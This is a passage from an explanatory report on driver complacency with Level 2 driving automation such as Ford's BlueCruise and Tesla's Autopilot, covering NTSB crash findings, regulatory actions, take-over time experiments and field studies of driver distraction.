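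The NTSB names impairment and distraction as the probable cause and says that the distraction stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise. The evidence for overreliance is weak, because the driver had been in hands-free mode for only 86 seconds. Data sent from the car also show that her eyes were off the road at about 77 mph half a minute before hands-free mode began, when BlueCruise was not active. She may have been looking for the controls, but she was drunk and looked away even while steering for herself, so automation isn't needed to explain why she looked away later. In a news release, the NTSB (2026) says that overreliance contributed to both crashes and does not mention alcohol. The evidence for overreliance is much stronger in the San Antonio crash, since police found no signs of intoxication in that driver and he knew the system well.

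Ford responds that investigators found no defect. They found both cars mechanically sound, and the emergency braking had performed well in the safety tests of the time, though none of those tests used a stationary car at speeds like those in the crashes. The NTSB considers Ford's driver-monitoring camera an improvement on measuring steering-wheel torque alone, and it praises Ford for restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways. But it criticizes Ford for letting drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise and for not requiring them to use the car's speed-limit system. Even with that system on, drivers could set the speed up to 20 mph over the limit.

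Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings than Ford's 2022 system met.

| | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | 10 seconds in any 30 count as distraction |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
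| Phone held high on the wheel | Not detected | Must detect it at the upper left or right |

These rules might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The NTSB says the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but the long look that set off the warning 29 seconds before impact happened almost entirely before that period began, so the records support only 10 to 13 seconds. Counting short looks might not have produced an earlier warning than the one he received 8 seconds before impact. A warning that continued until he had watched the road for two full seconds would probably have helped more.

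### What regulators did

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers, including Tesla, to find a better way than steering-wheel torque to tell whether a driver was engaged (recommendation H-17-42). By 2020, all of them except Tesla had replied. Tesla began using a cabin camera to monitor drivers in 2021. In 2026, the NTSB still listed the recommendation as open, with acceptable responses from five companies and an unacceptable one from the sixth.

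The NTSB also asked NHTSA and SAE International to write performance standards for driver monitoring. SAE never replied, and NHTSA told investigators in 2025 that it could write them alone but had not yet done so. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

In its 2026 report, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that counts repeated short looks away from the road and can tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road. It asked Ford to put the same monitoring in its new cars, keep emergency braking on while BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines covering maximum speeds and ways to keep drivers engaged.

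NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. Of the remaining 467, it classed 211 as frontal collisions that an attentive driver had time to avoid or make less severe. In another 145 the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part.

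The 211 frontal collisions are the best evidence that the crashes the NTSB investigated were not isolated cases. They don't show how often drivers fail to monitor Autopilot, because nobody counted the times when a driver noticed a hazard and braked.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended use of the system for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked, citing crashes in cars that had received it. Owners also had to opt in to part of the update and could reverse that part.

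NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which drives on city streets but still requires constant supervision. In October 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, into 2.88 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. Those reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua news agency story. These inquiries concern the software's mistakes more than the driver's attention, but the driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to catch those mistakes.

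Regulators have made more progress on automatic braking, which does not depend on the driver noticing a hazard, than on keeping drivers attentive. A federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires emergency braking that avoids a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in darkness as well as daylight. Above that speed, the brakes only have to activate. The NTSB calculates that if a car traveling at 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. According to one study it cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 percent at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph.

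### When the system was on but the driver was in control

Manufacturers must report certain serious crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. From July 2021 to December 2025 Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, and Ford reported 35. Much of that gap may come from how the companies learn of crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

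The 30-second rule also covers crashes that have little to do with complacency. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told sheriff's deputies that a driver-assistance system was in use (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 involving Teslas and driver assistance since 2016 (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). In July, the NTSB confirmed that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026).

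The driver had done so by pressing the accelerator. A driver who does that, on purpose or by mistake, is controlling the car's speed instead of leaving it to the automation. To show complacency, investigators need evidence of where the driver was looking and what the car was doing by itself, because neither can be inferred from the system being on.

A driver who overrides the automation can still be complacent, as *Benavides v. Tesla* shows. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which prevented the cruise control from braking. But he admitted that he was not watching the road, and said he had expected the car to help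 if something was in the way.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he was speeding and had overridden the system while he searched for his phone. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

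## What experiments and road studies show about drivers taking back control

A driver taking back control has to notice the hazard or alert, work out what it means, choose a response, move hands and feet to the controls, and brake or steer. Take-over time covers all of these steps. Researchers measure it from the moment the hazard appears or the car issues a take-over request, a signal to resume control. The time budget is how long the driver has before the automation reaches its limit or the car crashes.

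### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined results from 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The 520 average take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from drivers who were shown a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry.

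To isolate the effect of each condition, Zhang and colleagues compared groups within the same experiment.

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Take-over request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
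| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 seconds |

The last comparison is based on five or fewer studies. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, also found that tasks occupying the eyes, mind and hands delayed takeover more than tasks occupying only the eyes and mind.

Drivers with more time to take over use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow take-over isn't necessarily dangerous. It is more worrying that drivers get faster with practice, because most experiments tested the same people repeatedly. The published averages therefore probably make drivers look faster than they would be in their first real emergency.

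Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, reviewed 25 papers and found a mean takeover time of 2.96 seconds. They then studied how long people take when nothing is urgent. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reports that 26 people in a simulator travelled at 70 mph and took over when asked, but only once they felt safe. The median time was 4.6 seconds with no other task and 6.1 seconds while reading a magazine. The slowest response, almost 26 seconds, came from someone who was not reading.

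Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers and should not base routine handovers on times measured in emergencies. In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that too little notice, such as seven seconds, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly.

Experiments nevertheless often give drivers seven seconds to take over, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint's (2026) review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. The review tabulates eleven studies, which recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds. Eight of them recommend the longest time they tested, or a longer one, so those eight can't show where extra time stops helping. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's take-over time and add a buffer. They warn that drivers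 may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

### Why the average misleads

Take-over times are right-skewed, with most people responding within a few seconds and a few taking much longer. Zhang and colleagues also found that the spread grows with the mean (a correlation of 0.82), so a condition that slows the average driver tends to cause even longer delays among the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

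One experiment tabulated by Liang and colleagues can serve as an example. Young drivers with no other task took 3.52 seconds on average to take over in dense traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. They were travelling at 120 km/h (75 mph) with a time budget of 7 seconds. Suppose their times followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

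σ² = ln(1 + 1.17² / 3.52²) ≈ 0.105, so σ ≈ 0.324

μ = ln 3.52 − σ² / 2 ≈ 1.206

The share of drivers who take longer than t seconds is 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, about 1.1 percent of drivers take longer than 7 seconds. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would give about 0.15 percent, because it leaves out the skew toward longer times.

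Even 1.1 percent is too low, because a driver who first brakes after 6.9 seconds will still crash. Stopping from 120 km/h at 9 m/s² takes the distance the car would cover in v / 2a ≈ 1.85 seconds at its initial speed. A driver who means to stop therefore has to start braking within 5.15 seconds, and about 9 percent would start too late.

Now suppose the drivers are holding a phone, which adds 1.33 seconds to the mean, and the spread grows in proportion.

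| | Mean take-over time | No response within 7 seconds | Too late to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other task | 3.52 seconds | 1% | 9% |
| Holding a phone | 4.85 seconds | 10% | 36% |

The mean rises by 38 percent, but the share who brake too late to stop quadruples. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict crash rates, since drivers can steer around an obstacle and may react faster when they see danger. But the published averages leave out people who never responded, which makes slow responses look rarer than they are.

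### When the car gives no warning

Most of this research measures how drivers respond to a take-over request. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without one. A Level 2 car may give no request, because it often fails by not recognising the hazard, and Uber's car in Tempe gave its alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Zhang and colleagues found a shorter average take-over time for Level 2 (2.14 seconds) than for higher levels (2.80 seconds), but Level 2 owners may not respond as quickly on the road, because participants in Level 2 experiments are supposed to be watching and know they are being tested.

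Eriksson's thesis describes two experiments closer to the Level 2 problem. In one, the automation failed just as the car ahead braked, and drivers with automatic steering and cruise control took about 2.5 seconds to brake. People driving manually typically need about one second to respond to sudden braking. In the other experiment, more than a third of drivers failed to regain control after their adaptive cruise control failed.

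Nearly all the studies in Zhang and colleagues' review used simulators, and only five used real cars. Participants in a simulator can't be hurt, which may make them slower to take back control. Response time is also an incomplete measure of safety, because in several experiments drivers with little time to take over responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

Drivers can do well in a real car when they get a clear warning. In *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 Volvo employees played a tablet game on a test track while the car drove at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The car signalled them to take over 9 to 11 seconds before a simulated roadworks zone. All of them took over well before the cones, and nobody crashed. However, the zone was not much of a surprise, because they had driven through it twice before using the automation.

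### Is watching the road enough?

An earlier set of test-track experiments removed the warning. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 drivers (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018), 76 of them in the two experiments most relevant here. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later analysed those 76 drivers' responses in detail (*Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, 2021).

Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo for 30 minutes while a safety driver in the back seat controlled it to simulate very reliable automation. The Volvo followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The experimenters had warned participants that the system might not handle objects in the lane and told them to intervene when necessary. Participants who looked away for too long got reminders.

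At the end of the drive, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary object about 60 metres (200 feet) away, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. Participants could have glimpsed it from a crest several seconds earlier. Once the car ahead moved, they had about three seconds before impact, and the Volvo neither braked nor warned them. Stopping in time required hard braking that began within about two seconds, though most of those who avoided the object steered around it.

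Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object, although they were looking at it. About a third of those 21 never put their hands on the wheel, and nearly half never steered. Drivers who were required to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as those who were not (9 of 30, compared with 12 of 46).

The groups differed in how much they trusted the car. All 21 drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had highly trusted it to handle the situation, as did 25 of those who avoided the object. None of the 26 drivers who reported low trust crashed. Almost all of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. They saw the object but didn't understand in time that they had to act themselves.

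The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the crashes, because participants gave them afterwards and the outcome may have influenced their answers. Participants also knew they were in an experiment, and may have assumed that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous. But they hit the car at about the same rate as the bag, so they weren't simply choosing to run over something harmless.

Where drivers look still matters. About 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. A camera that tracked their gaze throughout the drive could have flagged many of them, but one that checked only the last few seconds would have detected no problem.

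The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reported similar findings. Drivers using hands-off automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later and closer to a collision than when they drove manually. But the automation had no consistent effect on how soon they first looked at a hazard.

### What drivers do on real roads

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab to record ten volunteers driving a Volvo S90 for four weeks. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* counts drivers as disengaged when they use electronics in a way that occupies their eyes and hands, or take their hands off the wheel. At first, volunteers were about equally likely to be disengaged with or without Pilot Assist, Volvo's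 Level 2 system. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged with Pilot Assist as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. With the system on, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

The study of ten people was small, and a follow-up with 29 drivers in three groups gave a less clear result. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that drivers in one group were distracted more than 30 percent of the time they used Pilot Assist throughout the month. Those drivers started doing other things without first having weeks of reliable automation. IIHS also studied 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot, and Reuters' *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024)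 reported that some drivers in the two studies easily got around the rules meant to limit distraction.

People are often distracted when they drive manually, so a figure of 30 percent means little without a comparison. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* cites one large American dataset in which observable distractions appeared in 52 percent of normal driving. Studies define distraction differently, so the best evidence comes from comparing the same drivers with and without automation. IIHS made this comparison and found more distraction with Pilot Assist than without it.

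Drivers give mixed accounts of their own behavior. Respondents to the survey in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* said they monitored their car most of the time and rarely texted or slept. But some of the Tesla users interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* admitted to letting their minds wander, falling asleep, or hanging weights on the steering wheel to fool its sensor.

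The main contrary evidence is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), also from MIT, in which Fridman and colleagues examined what Tesla drivers did when Autopilot ran into difficulty. The drivers used Autopilot for about a third of their miles but remained "functionally vigilant", meaning they noticed the problems and took over in time.

Professional test drivers also did well in *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016), an analysis of company reports from California. Google's and Mercedes-Benz's drivers took an average of about 0.83 seconds to resume control after a system failure. The two companies' drivers were equally fast, even though Google's system disengaged only about once every 900 miles and Mercedes-Benz's about once a mile. Human backups do prevent crashes, at least when they are trained employees. Google simulated 69 occasions when its drivers took over for safety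 reasons and found that 13 would have ended in a collision if they had not. Over the same period, the companies reported no accident in which the automated car was at fault.

But the 0.83 seconds is measured from an alert, so it leaves out the time a driver needs to spot a problem that the car has missed. Reaction times also rose as the companies' cars covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust. The correlations were very weak (0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google), so mileage accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in reaction times.

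The reassuring and worrying studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. IIHS recorded how often drivers did things other than driving, while Fridman and colleagues looked at whether drivers coped when the car needed help. A driver can glance at a phone on an empty highway and still watch closely at a difficult junction. Early versions of Autopilot made frequent mistakes, and laboratory research suggests that people monitor automation better when it is unreliable. If that is why Fridman's drivers stayed vigilant, drivers may become less vigilant as the software improves.

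Fridman and colleagues also started from moments when drivers had taken over, so they were less likely to count hazards that a driver missed without consequence. Dixit and colleagues report that California had one road death for every 108 million miles driven, and a study of a few dozen drivers covers too few miles to measure such rare, fatal lapses.

### Do lapses matter if there are fewer crashes overall?

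People driving without automation also cause crashes. If partial automation prevents more crashes than its drivers' lapses cause, it makes the roads safer even though those drivers monitor it poorly.

Tesla says its figures show a large safety benefit from Autopilot. In 2025 it reported more than six million miles per crash with Autopilot in use, compared with roughly 700,000 miles per crash nationally. But Tesla counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another active restraint, while the national figure also includes many milder crashes reported to the police. Drivers also use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. And Teslas are newer than the average car and have automatic emergency braking, which works whether or not Autopilot is on.

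Automation can appear much safer than manual driving just because drivers use it more on safer roads. Suppose a car crashes once every 2 million miles on highways and once every 500,000 miles elsewhere, with or without automation. If 90 percent of automated miles but only 30 percent of manual miles are on highways, the car will average about 1.5 million miles per crash with automation and 650,000 without it. This makes automation look more than twice as safe.

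Differences in reporting can also make automation look worse than it is. Dixit and colleagues calculated one crash per 47,148 miles for Google's test cars and one per 2.07 million miles for ordinary cars in California. Google had to report every crash, however minor, on any road, while the state figure left out local streets. Almost all the Google crashes were minor, and in most of them another driver had hit Google's car.

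Insurers can make a fairer comparison, between cars with partial automation and similar cars without it. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published analyses of Nissan and BMW cars that found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes, and did not show that it caused more. Insurers usually know which features a car has but not whether the driver was using them, so these studies mix automated miles with all the others and could miss a real effect.

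A proven overall benefit would mean that a car with partial automation and a driver who supervises it imperfectly is safer than a car without the automation, but lapses could still cause harm. Whether a manufacturer should improve its driver monitoring depends on whether better monitoring would make the same car safer.
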